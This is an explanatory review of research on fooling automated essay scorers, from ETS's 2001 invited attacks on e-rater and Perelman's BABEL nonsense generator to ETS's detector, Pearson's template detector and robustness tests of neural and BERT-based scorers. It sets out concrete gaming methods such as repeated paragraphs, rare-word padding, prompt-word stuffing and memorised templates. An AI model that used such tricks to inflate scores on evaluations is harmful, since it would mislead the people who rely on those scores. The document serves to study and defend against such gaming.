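The researchers later summarised the study in a chapter of Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research. The 27 participants were undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors, ETS specialists in writing assessment, and the coordinator of a university language centre.

The study used four GRE prompts. Two were "issue" prompts, which ask for the writer's own view, and two were "argument" prompts, which ask the writer to judge the logic of a short argument without agreeing or disagreeing with its conclusion. Each participant received two prompts and was supposed to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that e-rater would score lower. The writers also had to explain why they expected each essay to fool e-rater.

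The researchers gave the experts a description of the first version of e-rater, covering its general approach, its specific techniques and particular cue words that it searched for.

Two trained human raters scored each essay using the ordinary GRE criteria. They knew the study's general purpose but not what the writer of any given essay was trying to do. The researchers then compared e-rater's score with the average of the two human scores.

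### Inflating and deflating scores

The two human raters came within one point of each other on 92% of the 63 essays, while e-rater came within one point of a human rater on only about 65%. On ordinary GRE essays, both figures had been above 90%. The raters gave identical scores on 52% of the 63 essays, and e-rater matched a rater exactly on 34%.

The two human raters' scores correlated at .82, almost the same as on ordinary GRE essays (.85 for issue prompts and .83 for argument prompts). E-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37. The tricks therefore hardly affected how consistently the raters ranked the essays, but e-rater's ranking no longer predicted theirs well.

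The writers intended 30 of the essays to score too high and 24 to score too low, and made no prediction for the other nine. Inflating a score was much easier than deflating one. E-rater scored higher than the human average on 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high (87%), but lower on only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low (42%). The table shows how large the gaps were.

| Gap in the intended direction | Meant to score too high | Meant to score too low |
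|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to less than 3 points | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| None, or a gap in the wrong direction | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

The headline percentages count half-point gaps as successes, which favors the writers. If one rater gave an essay a 3 and the other a 4, their average was 3.5, so any whole-number score from e-rater was at least half a point away. In most of the half-point cases, e-rater had probably given the same score as one of the raters. If only gaps of one point or more count, the writers inflated 20 of 30 scores (67%) and deflated 6 of 24 (25%). With a two-point minimum, they inflated 8 and deflated 3.

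Part of the inflation may also have occurred because e-rater gave few very high or very low scores at the time. A writer could get a score that was too high by submitting a deliberately terrible essay, which e-rater would rate as mediocre. But the same tendency should have made it easy to get a score that was too low for an excellent essay, and most attempts to do that failed.

A more likely reason for the imbalance is that good essays usually contain the features e-rater counts. A writer who develops an idea properly tends to produce a fairly long text with relevant vocabulary and a recognisable structure. Writing an excellent essay without these features takes skill, but adding them to a bad essay is easy. Some of the writers may also have failed to write an essay good enough for e-rater to undervalue, since human raters gave the whole set an average score of only about 3.2 out of 6.

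### Repeated paragraphs and other tricks

Repetition produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and those of the human raters. Some writers copied the same set of paragraphs several times. Others disguised the repetition a little by rewording the first sentence of a paragraph, replacing a few key words and changing the order of the remaining sentences. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most successful entry was one paragraph repeated 37 times.

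The formulas for the later V.2 show why this might work. Suppose a paragraph of 60 words contains one grammatical error. On its own, the paragraph has an error rate of (1 + 1)/60, or .033. Thirty-seven copies contain 37 errors in 2,220 words, which gives (37 + 1)/2,220, or .017. The rate falls by about half because the added 1 matters much less in the longer text.

Copying does not affect the features for vocabulary and word length, because both are averages. It also does not affect the comparison with earlier essays on the same prompt, because 37 copies multiply every word's count by the same number. If the program treats each copy as a new main point with its own support, three copies are enough to supply all the main points the organization feature looks for. Copying is likely to lower only the style feature, which has a small weight. Without a separate check for repetition, V.2 would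 probably have given the trick a high score too.

Other essays had faulty logic, rambled or missed the point, but got inflated scores because they used relevant content words, complex sentences and other features that raised e-rater's scores. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, gives another example from the full report. Some essays used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with its argument instead of analysing it. E-rater gave some of these the top score of 6, while human raters gave them very low scores.

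This seems a more serious weakness than the repeated paragraphs. Anyone who looked at an essay with 37 identical paragraphs would see that it was bad, and a program can easily be given a rule to detect the repetition. An essay in which the writer agrees with a bad argument in fluent, relevant prose looks much like an ordinary weak answer, so to score it correctly a program has to detect that the writer has not done the task.

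The attempts to lower scores varied less in their success. According to NCTE's summary, the essays e-rater undervalued included some with subtle transitions between ideas and others with frequent literary allusions. A human reader can follow a transition from the sense of two sentences, even if no word such as "however" marks it. Writers who do this in a real test aren't trying to trick anyone, so undervaluing it would be unfair, but the study found only a handful of cases.

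### What invited attacks can show

A study like this can show that a weakness exists and that informed people can find it. This doesn't require a representative sample, because a single essay is enough to show that the early e-rater could give a high score to a repeated paragraph.

The percentages are much less informative. They depend on who took part, how hard they tried and what they knew about the program. Few real candidates in 2001 would have had a description of e-rater's techniques and cue words from the people who built it. The 65% agreement rate therefore doesn't show how e-rater performed in real exams, where most people presumably just answered the question. The study also didn't measure how many candidates would use these tricks if they knew about them.

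The success rate may overstate how often even these writers could fool e-rater. The 27 writers were asked for four essays each, or 108 in all, but the researchers received only 63. People who couldn't think of a good trick may have been less likely to submit one. But a candidate with access to a coaching company or to repeated practice scores might do better than an academic working from a description.

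The writers studied e-rater and aimed their essays at it, but nobody made an equivalent attempt to fool the human raters, so the study doesn't show how well people would have resisted attacks designed for them. The raters also knew what the study was about, which may have made them more alert to empty or illogical writing than someone scoring a large pile of ordinary essays. That would hardly matter for an essay made of 37 copies of one paragraph, but it could have widened the gap between human and e-rater scores on essays that were fluent and wrong.

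Despite these limits, the study tested e-rater on essays written to fool it, which agreement statistics had not covered. In 2006, Attali and Burstein called it the only published study to directly address the objection that machine scoring works only for good-faith essays, and they wrote that more such studies were needed.

### What ETS concluded and changed

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. According to NCTE, the full report, which ETS published about its own product, concluded that e-rater should not be used without human scorers and suggested training those scorers better in the aspects of writing that e-rater overlooks.

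ETS also changed e-rater. This study led to the repetition flag, and other research led to filters for off-topic essays. Some of these filters check for very little overlap with the words of the prompt, and others check for heavy repetition of substantive words. According to an overview chapter in Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS has modified or eliminated most of the mechanisms that inflated the scores.

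That is plausible for repetition, but less so for essays that used the right words to make a bad argument. Borrowing the prompt's key phrases increases an essay's overlap with the prompt, so a filter for too little overlap will not catch it. The advisory for copied text could easily miss a few phrases worked into new sentences.

On the GRE, ETS relied on human raters to catch whatever the filters missed. When it introduced e-rater in 2008, it used the program only to check the first rater's score, and a second person read the essay if e-rater's rounded score differed from that score at all.

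Schools that use a scorer without a human rater have no such protection. *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, an undated page by FairTest, an American group that campaigns against standardised testing, reports that a Virginia schoolboy named Zachary VanDerwerker tried out his school's new ETS scoring program. Asked to describe his school, he wrote eight identical paragraphs, each repeating eight times a sentence about wanting to see if the program worked. He received a 4, the highest score available.

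His mother, a prominent critic of Virginia's tests, then pasted in the opening of a Stephen King story in response to a prompt about the qualities of a good friend. It got a 3. When she pasted the same paragraphs in twice, it got a 4. This is an anecdote from people with a clear point of view, but the second test is useful because only the number of copies changed. Researchers have since tested repetition more systematically, for example in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020).

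### Perelman's essay on teaching assistants

In 2012, more than a decade after the ETS study, e-rater still gave its top score, a 6, to an essay by Perelman with an absurd argument. He wrote the essay without a text-generating program and blamed the high cost of college on greedy teaching assistants. The news report *Erater robotic essay grader effectiveness* quotes the essay's claims that the average teaching assistant earns six times as much as a college president and receives benefits such as private jets, holidays in the South Seas and starring roles in films.

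Unlike the repeated paragraphs, this essay would have passed a check for copying. The quoted sentences are grammatical and on topic. One of them begins with "In addition" and refers to a "plethora" of benefits. Perelman had complained that e-rater's vocabulary features would score "plethora" and "myriad" higher than "many". The ridiculous claims did not lower the essay's score, because e-rater did not check facts.

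The 6 was too high, but it is less clear by how much. NCTE complains that testing programmes tell human raters not to judge an essay's factual accuracy, so a rater who followed such instructions might have been more lenient than an ordinary reader. Some raters might also have enjoyed the joke and scored the essay as satire. But the essay explained the cost of college entirely with false claims, so anyone judging the strength of its reasoning would have had to consider them.

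The essay shows that a bad argument could still get a top score from e-rater after the changes ETS made following the earlier study. But it is a single example by a determined critic who knew the program well, so, like the invited attacks of 2001, it does not show how often e-rater made such mistakes. Perelman later automated the idea with the BABEL Generator, a program that produces incoherent essays full of the features that raise automated scores.

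## Computer-generated nonsense essays and the detector built against them

Perelman, a critic of machine scoring, decided in 2014 to test its defenders' standard reply that an expert writer might fool the program but a student could not. With three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, he built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), which turns one to three keywords into about 500 words of nonsense. Perelman reasons in *BABEL Generator* that a computer is less intelligent than any student, so if its gibberish gets high scores, students could learn to get them by similar means.

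This argument has a gap, because BABEL's essays are good evidence about the scorer but poor evidence about what students can do. BABEL doesn't understand what it writes, but it has a much larger stock of rare words than most students and doesn't run out of time, so it is unusually well equipped to do well on the features e-rater measures.

### How BABEL builds an essay

The team that built BABEL met once a week for four weeks and worked mainly from the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater V.2. According to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, the generator builds on the Dada engine, which produces random text from a grammar, a set of sentence patterns with slots and lists of words that can fill each slot. Nobody has described BABEL's workings in detail, but the patterns are easy to see in the published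 samples.

Given the keywords "snow" and "holidays", for example, BABEL generated the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" and the answer that "snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian". An essay on careers repeats the two sentences with different words filled in. In several samples, the writer also claims to have learned in a class, such as semiotics or theory of knowledge, that the keyword is the most fundamental [noun] of humanity.

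BABEL uses keywords without regard to their meaning. Cody (2014), in *Computerized Grading*, describes a radio interview in which the host suggested the topic "Fair Elections Act". BABEL's essay began with a fun fair and then discussed "act" as a separate subject.

This design supplies most of what e-rater counts. The patterns are largely grammatical, so the error rates stay low. The long, rare words in the slots raise the vocabulary and word-length features, and the paragraphs include the usual transitions. The samples do contain errors, such as "enlightenmented" and "a affirmation", but Perelman cites research in which Criterion, the ETS service behind e-rater's error counts, detected only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors.

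### Scores on the GRE practice site

Perelman got his e-rater scores by paying for Score It Now, a website that used e-rater to score practice essays by people preparing for the GRE. He says ETS had previously given him access to e-rater but would now do so only if he let it review his publications and remove references to the company or its product.

The site accepted essays of up to 1,000 words. To get closer to that limit, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. He obtained scores for 38 essays, half on issue prompts and half on argument prompts. Four essays scored 4, eighteen scored 5 and sixteen scored 6.

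Fourteen of the sixteen essays that scored 6 had between 950 and 999 words. On its own this proves little about length, because more than half of all the essays were that long. Perelman's list of individual scores allows a better comparison:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621–946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

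Two thirds of the longest essays scored 6, compared with a sixth of the middle group and none of the shortest. Length itself probably explains the difference, because every essay was equally meaningless and the longer ones were no better. However, Perelman did not assign lengths at random, and the longer essays also had more paragraphs. Another essay, of 1,071 words, received a 0 and an advisory that it was too long to score accurately, although the same kind of nonsense had scored 6 at 998 words.

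The issue essays averaged 5.4 and the argument essays 5.3, although the two tasks ask for different kinds of writing. Perelman infers that e-rater's scoring algorithms for them are almost identical. ETS fits a separate model to each task, as Cahill and colleagues explain, but the models use the same kinds of features, and BABEL essays have plenty of those features in either task. The site also returned comments, one of which praised "a clear and insightful position on the issue". These were presumably stock descriptions of the score level, so a wrong score also produced misleading feedback.

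BABEL's essays also got high scores from the three other programs the team could use: LightSide, EASE (developed at MIT for the online course provider edX), and My Access, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric. Perelman gives individual scores only for e-rater. The essay about the Fair Elections Act got 5.4 out of 6, but Cody does not name the program that scored it.

The team could not test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. In 2012, two years before BABEL existed, a *New York Times* reporter asked Pearson to give Perelman access. A Pearson executive declined because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". Pearson's program may have had the same weakness, but there is no evidence either way.

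In 2019 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, repeated the experiment with two BABEL essays. Each scored 4 on Score It Now, according to *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms*, a news summary by DeepLearning.AI. These scores are lower than most of Perelman's, but they aren't clear evidence that e-rater had improved, because BABEL normally generates about 500 words, and four of Perelman's five essays near that length also scored 4.

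### ETS repeats the experiment on a larger scale

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Chodorow was a professor at Hunter College. For their 2018 study, they randomly chose 100 prompts from five tasks in three real tests, picked out each prompt's key terms by hand, and used BABEL to generate at least 1,000 essays per prompt. They report a total of 106,239 essays, but the task totals in their table add up to 109,211. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

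The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5 and issued no advisories. The 2016 version added features that measured discourse coherence, overall grammaticality (based on how common the essay's word sequences are), and, for task E only, how well the essay used its source material. The table shows the 2016 scores, most of which Perelman read from ETS's charts. He identifies the tests as the GRE, probably the Praxis test for teachers, and the TOEFL.

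| Task | What candidates write | 2016 scores of BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|
| A | Their own view on an issue (graduate school test) | Mostly 4, the rest 3 |
| B | A critique of an argument (graduate school test) | Mostly 3, the rest 4 |
| C | Their own view, with reasons and examples (teacher test) | About three quarters 5, most others 4 |
| D | A short opinion essay (English test) | Mostly 4, some 3 |
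| E | A comparison of two sources (English test) | Almost all 5 |

The new features lowered the scores for A, B and D, a real improvement, but made little difference to C and none to E. The result for E is the most worrying. E requires candidates to report what two particular sources say, so an essay that reports nothing should be easier to recognise as a failure than in a task that accepts any opinion.

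The 5s on the English test may have been the highest possible score. Perelman assumes that all five tasks used a scale from 1 to 6, but *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes a high-stakes English test, scored by e-rater, on which the highest final score was 5. If task E came from this test, e-rater gave full marks to nearly all of the nonsense essays for that task.

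### Why abnormal essays get high scores

For comparison, Cahill and colleagues selected about 97,000 essays by real candidates on the same prompts, with a similar spread of e-rater scores. They then checked whether the two groups had earned those scores in the same way. For each feature they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of BABEL essays with a value of *x* or less on the feature, and F₂(x) is the same share for the real essays. *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any *x*. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap.

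| Feature | *D* across the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.00 |
| Overall grammaticality | .97–1.00 |
| Word length | .97–.99 |
| Collocations and prepositions | .93–.99 |
| Grammar errors | .75–.93 |
| Usage errors | .56–.75 |
| Organization | .39–.77 |
| Development | .26–.77 |
| Discourse coherence | .22–.88 |
| Sentence variety | .17–.43 |
| Mechanics errors | .21–.37 |

The nonsense and real essays did not overlap on e-rater's vocabulary measure in any of the five tasks. That measure would therefore have identified almost every BABEL essay, but e-rater used it only to calculate the score.

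Cahill and colleagues suggest that this happened because e-rater's formula uses each feature's value without checking whether that value is normal. Because the formula is a weighted sum, a value far above the usual range earns more credit. The earlier example of the padded essay used invented weights of .07 for vocabulary and .08 for word length. A very good human essay might be two standard deviations above average on both, which adds .07 × 2 + .08 × 2 = .30 to the weighted average. On the six-point scale this is worth .30 × 1.31/0.6, or about 0.7 points. If a BABEL essay is six standard deviations above average on both, the gain is three times as large, or 2.0 points. An essay that is average in every other way would then score 3.67 + 2.0 = 5.67, which rounds to 6. A cap on each feature would reduce the gain, but BABEL essays would still get the maximum credit the cap allowed.

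The underlying mistake is to assume that because rarer words go with better writing in ordinary essays, they also do so outside that range. The training essays probably include few or none written almost entirely in rare words, so the program cannot learn from them that the relationship eventually reverses. A straight line could not represent the reversal anyway.

The statistic does not show which group has the higher values. BABEL essays are clearly higher on vocabulary and word length, but they are probably lower on overall grammaticality, because their word combinations hardly ever occur in normal English. That may be why the 2016 scores fell. Despite its name, discourse coherence separated the groups much less, with a *D* of .22 on task B. It relies on transition words and chains of related words, and BABEL essays contain transition words and keep repeating their keywords.

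### The detector and its false alarms

ETS built a separate program that recognises BABEL essays and triggers a new advisory. Cahill and colleagues used a random forest, in which many decision trees each classify an essay from its e-rater features and the majority vote decides. They trained it on 80% of the BABEL and real essays and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified all 41,260 test essays, 21,851 from BABEL and 19,409 from real candidates.

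Perfect accuracy was not hard to reach, since a single cut-off on vocabulary would have done nearly as well. The researchers also split the essays at random, so the test set contained nonsense from the same generator, on the same prompts, as the training set. The result shows that the detector recognises unseen BABEL essays, but not how it would handle a different generator or a real candidate's essay that contained a few nonsensical paragraphs.

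The team also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests to see how often it would wrongly flag a candidate. The paper's table lists 1 flagged essay each for tasks A and B, none for C, 12 for D and 76 for E, a total of 90, or about one in 4,800. The abstract reports only the 76 from task E. Human raters had marked 58 of the 90 as unscorable, given 31 a score of 1 and given one a 2, although the abstract describes all the flagged essays as unscorable or scored 1.

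These false alarms would do little harm in a high-stakes test, because the advisory sends the essay to a second human rater and hardly any of the flagged essays had a good score. Where no human is available, as on a practice site, the researchers suggest reporting a 0, which would be harsher on a student whose genuine essay was flagged.

One of the flagged essays, about flatworms in Europe, refers to a "perusing" section and "characteristic predators" where one would expect a reading section and natural predators. It reads as if someone had replaced words in an existing text with synonyms, though the researchers do not suggest this. If so, at least one candidate submitted a crude human version of what BABEL produces, and its many spelling mistakes made it unlikely to fool anyone.

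Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general approach, based on whether the words in an essay belong together. They represented each content word as a list of 300 numbers learned from a very large collection of news articles, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of content words in the essay:

cohesion = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

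Here *n* is the number of content words, *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the number lists for two of those words, and the sum covers each pair once. BABEL essays averaged between .092 and .096 on every task. Real essays averaged .132 on task D and .103 on task E. The two groups overlapped much more on task E (*D* = .60) than on task D (*D* = .98).

The overlap would make the measure hard to use on task E. A cut-off at .099, two standard deviations above the BABEL average, would catch about 97% of BABEL essays on either task. If the scores follow a normal curve, it would also flag about 2% of the real essays on task D and 36% on task E.

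Low cohesion is closer to the real flaw in BABEL essays than rare words are, because replacing the rare words with common ones would not make the essays any more coherent. But the cohesion measure is an average that ignores word order, so shuffling the words of a good essay would not change its score. The measure would also miss Perelman's essay about teaching assistants and their private jets, because its words fit together well.

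The researchers wrote in 2018 that ETS was integrating their results into an improved version of e-rater. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023), in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe the classifier in a patent dated 26 December 2023. Motherboard got its two 4s after the 2018 study came out, so either the practice site did not yet use the detector or the detector did not stop the site from reporting a score.

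### Could a BABEL essay succeed in a real exam?

ETS and Perelman agree that no candidate will produce a BABEL essay in an exam. Cahill and colleagues at ETS conclude that BABEL, as an extreme form of gaming, is a limited practical threat. Perelman replies that the detector is therefore "a solution in search of a problem" and mainly serves ETS's public relations.

ETS's other defence is that a person also reads the essays in its high-stakes tests. Yoon and colleagues explain that a human rater sees each essay first. If the rater judges it gibberish, it goes to a second human, and e-rater never scores it. In a sample of more than two million essays from an English test, human raters set aside 0.47% as unscorable. E-rater's filter for text that isn't English caught another 0.02%.

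Andreas Oranje, a vice president at ETS, similarly described the machine as a check on the human rater in an interview for Marketplace's *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (2020). The interviewer asked about students who got perfect scores from another company's software by typing lists of keywords. Oranje answered that a system so easy to game is "obviously not a very good system" and needs another look, but that much depends on whether the score is for practice or for an important decision.

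Having a human rater is a good answer to the claim that a BABEL essay could earn a 6 on the GRE. Perelman's 6s came from a practice site with no human rater, and in the real exam the first person to read the essay would have stopped it. A human rater is less effective against a candidate who uses the same methods in moderation. Under the GRE rules that Perelman quotes, as ETS published them in early 2020, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. Oranje said that ETS did not want to tolerate gaps of more than about 1.5 points. Suppose the human rater correctly gives an essay a 3, but padding and rare words raise its e-rater score from 3 to 4. If a one-point gap counts as close agreement, nobody else reads the essay, and the candidate gains half a point.

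The defence is also weaker under hybrid scoring like that in Texas, where people read only some of the essays. It does not apply to practice tests and classroom tools, where the program scores essays alone.

### Has the detector fixed the fault?

Perelman mainly complains that the detector catches the output of his generator but does not change what e-rater rewards. The 2018 results support him. An essay that avoids the advisory still gets credit for long words and long paragraphs, and even the improved formula of 2016 gave almost all the task E nonsense a 5. He adds that the scores would have been higher if ETS had interleaved pairs of essays as he did. That seems likely for tasks A and B, because length strongly affected the scores in his trial, but nobody has tested it on the 2016 version.

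He is less convincing when he predicts that the detector will "almost certainly" miss students who pad their essays and memorise rare words. He did not test this prediction, though it is plausible because the detector learned from essays far more extreme than anything a student would write. But a student who escapes the detector by using fewer rare words also gains less from them. Cahill and colleagues point to an earlier ETS study in which replacing up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer ones left most scores unchanged. They also doubt that an essay with only a little nonsense would fool e-rater as well as a full BABEL essay does.

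BABEL proves that e-rater's formula could give its highest scores to meaningless text. ETS's defences don't change that, but they make it very unlikely that such text would get a high final score in an exam with human raters. Neither BABEL nor the detector measures how much an ordinary candidate could gain by adding some padding and a few dozen rare words to a mediocre essay, which matters more for a real test.

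The 2016 features are a better response to the criticism than the detector, because they lowered the actual scores on three of the five tasks. Perelman notes that the ETS paper does not report how well the new version agreed with human raters, or whether it still scored some groups of candidates higher or lower than people did. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether e-rater had become better at scoring writing or only gave lower scores to BABEL's style.

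### Patching one trick at a time

Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that their detector fits a common pattern in which someone finds a way to game a scorer and the developers then block it. ETS, for example, had already added a flag for repetition after the invited attacks of 2001. Cahill and colleagues expect to need outside critics, since developers will not think of every trick, and argue that it is perhaps more important to build features that cover more of what good writing involves. They suggest checking whether a verb makes sense with its subject and object, which would help with nonsense from any source.

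BABEL was easy to detect because it did not change. Once ETS had enough samples, it could build a detector that worked on all of them. Real candidates can switch methods when one stops working. Pearson has described this in the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take for university admission, jobs and residency.

Candidates can also game the scoring with a template, a prepared essay with gaps for the topic. Like BABEL, it uses fixed sentences with slots, but a person can memorise it and the sentences make sense. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, built a detector that compares each response with known templates and the prompt, then measures how much of the remaining text is the candidate's own writing.

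Detecting templated language is harder than detecting BABEL essays, even for people. When two human raters judged whether 4,000 responses contained templated language, they agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of only .45. Raters often gave candidates the benefit of the doubt until they had seen the same wording several times. On a small test set of 106 responses, the detector found 32 of the 55 that human raters considered heavily templated and did not wrongly flag any of the others. Pearson had set a high threshold to avoid penalising honest candidates. Some of the responses the detector missed used templates that were not on its list.

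After Pearson released the first version, the share of responses it flagged rose and then steadily declined. When the researchers looked at recent responses and at social media, they found that candidates had moved to new templates rather than given up on them, and that influencers were telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed a way to find others automatically. After each later release, detections jumped and then declined again. Pearson removed the percentages and dates from its chart, so the size and speed of these changes are unknown.

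The patches may still have helped. Samant and colleagues noticed that online videos increasingly told candidates that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they also had to address the topic, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes. Candidates who follow this advice have to write more of the essay themselves, but the researchers do not report whether candidates' own writing improved.

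## Controlled edits to real essays, from early scorers to language models

BABEL earned high scores with text that no candidate would write in an exam. Other researchers edit real candidates' answers. They have the machine score a set of answers, make one change to every answer, and have it score them again. They choose a change whose effect on a fair score they know, at least in direction. For instance, repeating an answer in full adds nothing to it, so its score should stay the same or fall. If the score rises, the repetition must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

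Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, an ETS patent for automating such tests, measure the result as the average gain in score:

Γ = (1/N) × Σ Score(edited answer *i*) − (1/N) × Σ Score(original answer *i*)

Here *N* is the number of answers. If 500 essays average 3.60 before the edit and 3.75 after it, Γ is 0.15 points. Γ can be zero even when every score changes, for example if an edit raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point. Some studies therefore report separately how many scores rose and how many fell.

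The invited attacks of 2001 depended on the skill of 27 writers. A program can apply an edit identically to thousands of essays, which gives a much better estimate of how much the edit raises scores.

### Rarer words in GRE essays

Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, tested whether candidates could raise their e-rater scores by using fancier words. As Cahill and colleagues describe the study, a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. This imitated a candidate who memorises a personal list of substitutions before the test. Between 80 and 90% of the e-rater scores did not change.

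Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only 10 words in a 200-word essay.

Rounding may also explain some of the stability. If e-rater reports whole numbers, an essay that rises from 3.6 to 3.7 gets a 4 both times. If the 10 to 20% of scores that changed all rose by one point, replacing ten words would have raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Replacing a quarter of the words would raise it by between half a point and a full point if the gain grew in proportion to the number of substitutions.

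The gain might not grow in proportion to the number of words replaced. More random substitutions also mean more words that don't fit their sentences, which could lower the essay's score on e-rater's feature for correct word combinations. But the vocabulary feature may respond much more strongly to large changes than to small ones. Its internal name, NWF_MEDIAN, suggests that it uses the median word when an essay's words are ranked by rarity. Replacing 10 words out of 200 can shift the median by at most ten places in that ranking, while replacing most of the words can move it to a very different part of the vocabulary.

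Perelman is therefore right that the study does not show how e-rater treats an essay full of rare words. The study is better evidence about real candidates, because 5% of a 500-word essay is 25 substitutions, already a lot for someone writing under a time limit. Most of the essays did not score higher with the substitutions.

### Length, question words and academic words in short answers

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, tried to game programs that score short answers in three ways: making the answers longer, adding words from the question, and adding general academic vocabulary. According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman used the three open-source systems that had done best in a public competition and found that some were much easier to game than others.

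Both researchers are also inventors on the ETS patent, which appears to describe the same experiment. It covers three scorers and ten questions. A program repeated each answer once or twice, added 15 or 30 words from the question, and added between 5 and 30 academic words. It tried these edits alone and in every combination, giving 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of each answer, including the original. For each scorer and question, the researchers picked the combination with the largest average gain.

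One scorer, identified only as JZ, was particularly easy to game. On four of the ten questions, the best combination of edits raised its average score by more than a point, a large gain because short answers are usually scored out of only a few points. Adding two more copies of the answer, with no other edit, raised JZ's scores by only 0.18 points on average, and the other two scorers' scores by less. All three gave some extra credit for words copied from the question.

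The largest gains are a best case for the attacker, since a candidate would not know which of the 53 edited versions worked best on a particular question. But those gains differed widely among three programs built for the same task. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody can tell from a scorer's design alone how easy it is to game.

The patent suggests using such results to fix the scorer, for example by flagging answers more than four standard deviations longer than average. That would catch crude copying, but it would not help much against adding words from the question, which need not make an answer unusually long.

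### Neural scorers that hardly react to large changes

In the later 2010s, researchers began to replace hand-designed features with neural networks, which learn from human-scored essays what predicts the score. Some of these scorers build on BERT, a language model that represents each word using the words around it. In principle, such a scorer can use word order and meaning, which e-rater's features mostly leave out.

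*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* tested four neural scorers and EASE, the older feature-based program from edX. The researchers applied 14 kinds of edit to 2,600 essays from the Hewlett Foundation's 2012 competition, changing up to a quarter of each essay's length. They added song lyrics, lines from political speeches, Wikipedia sentences, true and false facts, or repeated sentences. They also deleted or shuffled sentences, introduced grammatical errors and swapped words for synonyms.

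EASE raised the scores of about 80% of the edited essays, including 83% of those with added grammatical errors. The best of the neural scorers, a fairly simple network called LSTM-MoT, raised only 9% of the essays with added material and generally lowered the rest, by an average of 27% of the scale. A third scorer, which compares each new essay with stored examples of every score, changed scores by large amounts but almost at random. In one set of tests it raised 49% of the scores and lowered the others by about the same amount, so the average gain would have been close to zero.

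Irrelevant additions generally scored no worse than relevant ones. The scorers gave slightly more credit for true facts than for false ones, but adding false facts still raised about half of the scores from EASE and from the scorer with stored examples.

To check that the edits made the essays worse, the researchers surveyed 200 people. Between 69% and 92% of them, depending on the edit, scored the edited essay lower than the original. The average drop ranged from 16% for repeated sentences to 40% for grammatical errors. This supports the design's basic assumption, but the comparison with the machines is not quite fair, because participants saw the original next to the edited version, which makes an inserted song lyric much more obvious than it would be among ordinary essays. The researchers also chose edits on which the machines had done badly.

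The toolkit also includes essays generated by BABEL. The researchers write that almost all the scorers gave these essays at least 60% of the available marks, but their own results don't support this. In the table below, 0% is the lowest possible score on a prompt and 100% is the highest.

| Scorer | Average for BABEL essays over eight prompts | Lowest and highest prompt average |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow (neural) | 34% | 20%, 40% |
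| LSTM-MoT (neural) | 45% | 30%, 57% |
| EASE (feature-based) | 65% | 30%, 80% |
| Memory network (neural, stored examples) | 81% | 60%, 100% |
| BERT-based (neural) | 92% | 87%, 97% |

Two of the five scorers stayed below 60% on every prompt. The BERT-based scorer did worst, although its developers had trained it on off-topic essays and essays with shuffled paragraphs. BABEL's paragraphs are in no particular order but contain the keywords, so they don't closely resemble either kind of training example. A more advanced model, even one trained against gaming, did not necessarily give nonsense a lower score.

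### Scorers that depend on a few words

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) studied three neural scorers in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* to find out why a network that can use word order would give a scrambled essay much the same score. They call a scorer *overstable* if large changes to an essay hardly change its score, and *oversensitive* if small changes change the score a lot.

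They used a technique called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a score. It starts from an empty input, moves gradually towards the full essay, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word on the way. The contributions of all the words add up to the score:

F(x) = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

The researchers deleted the words that contributed least to each essay's score. With one word in four removed, the BERT-based scorer kept about 95% of its agreement with human raters. The memory network's scores changed by less than 1% when they deleted 40% of the words, which left most sentences ungrammatical.

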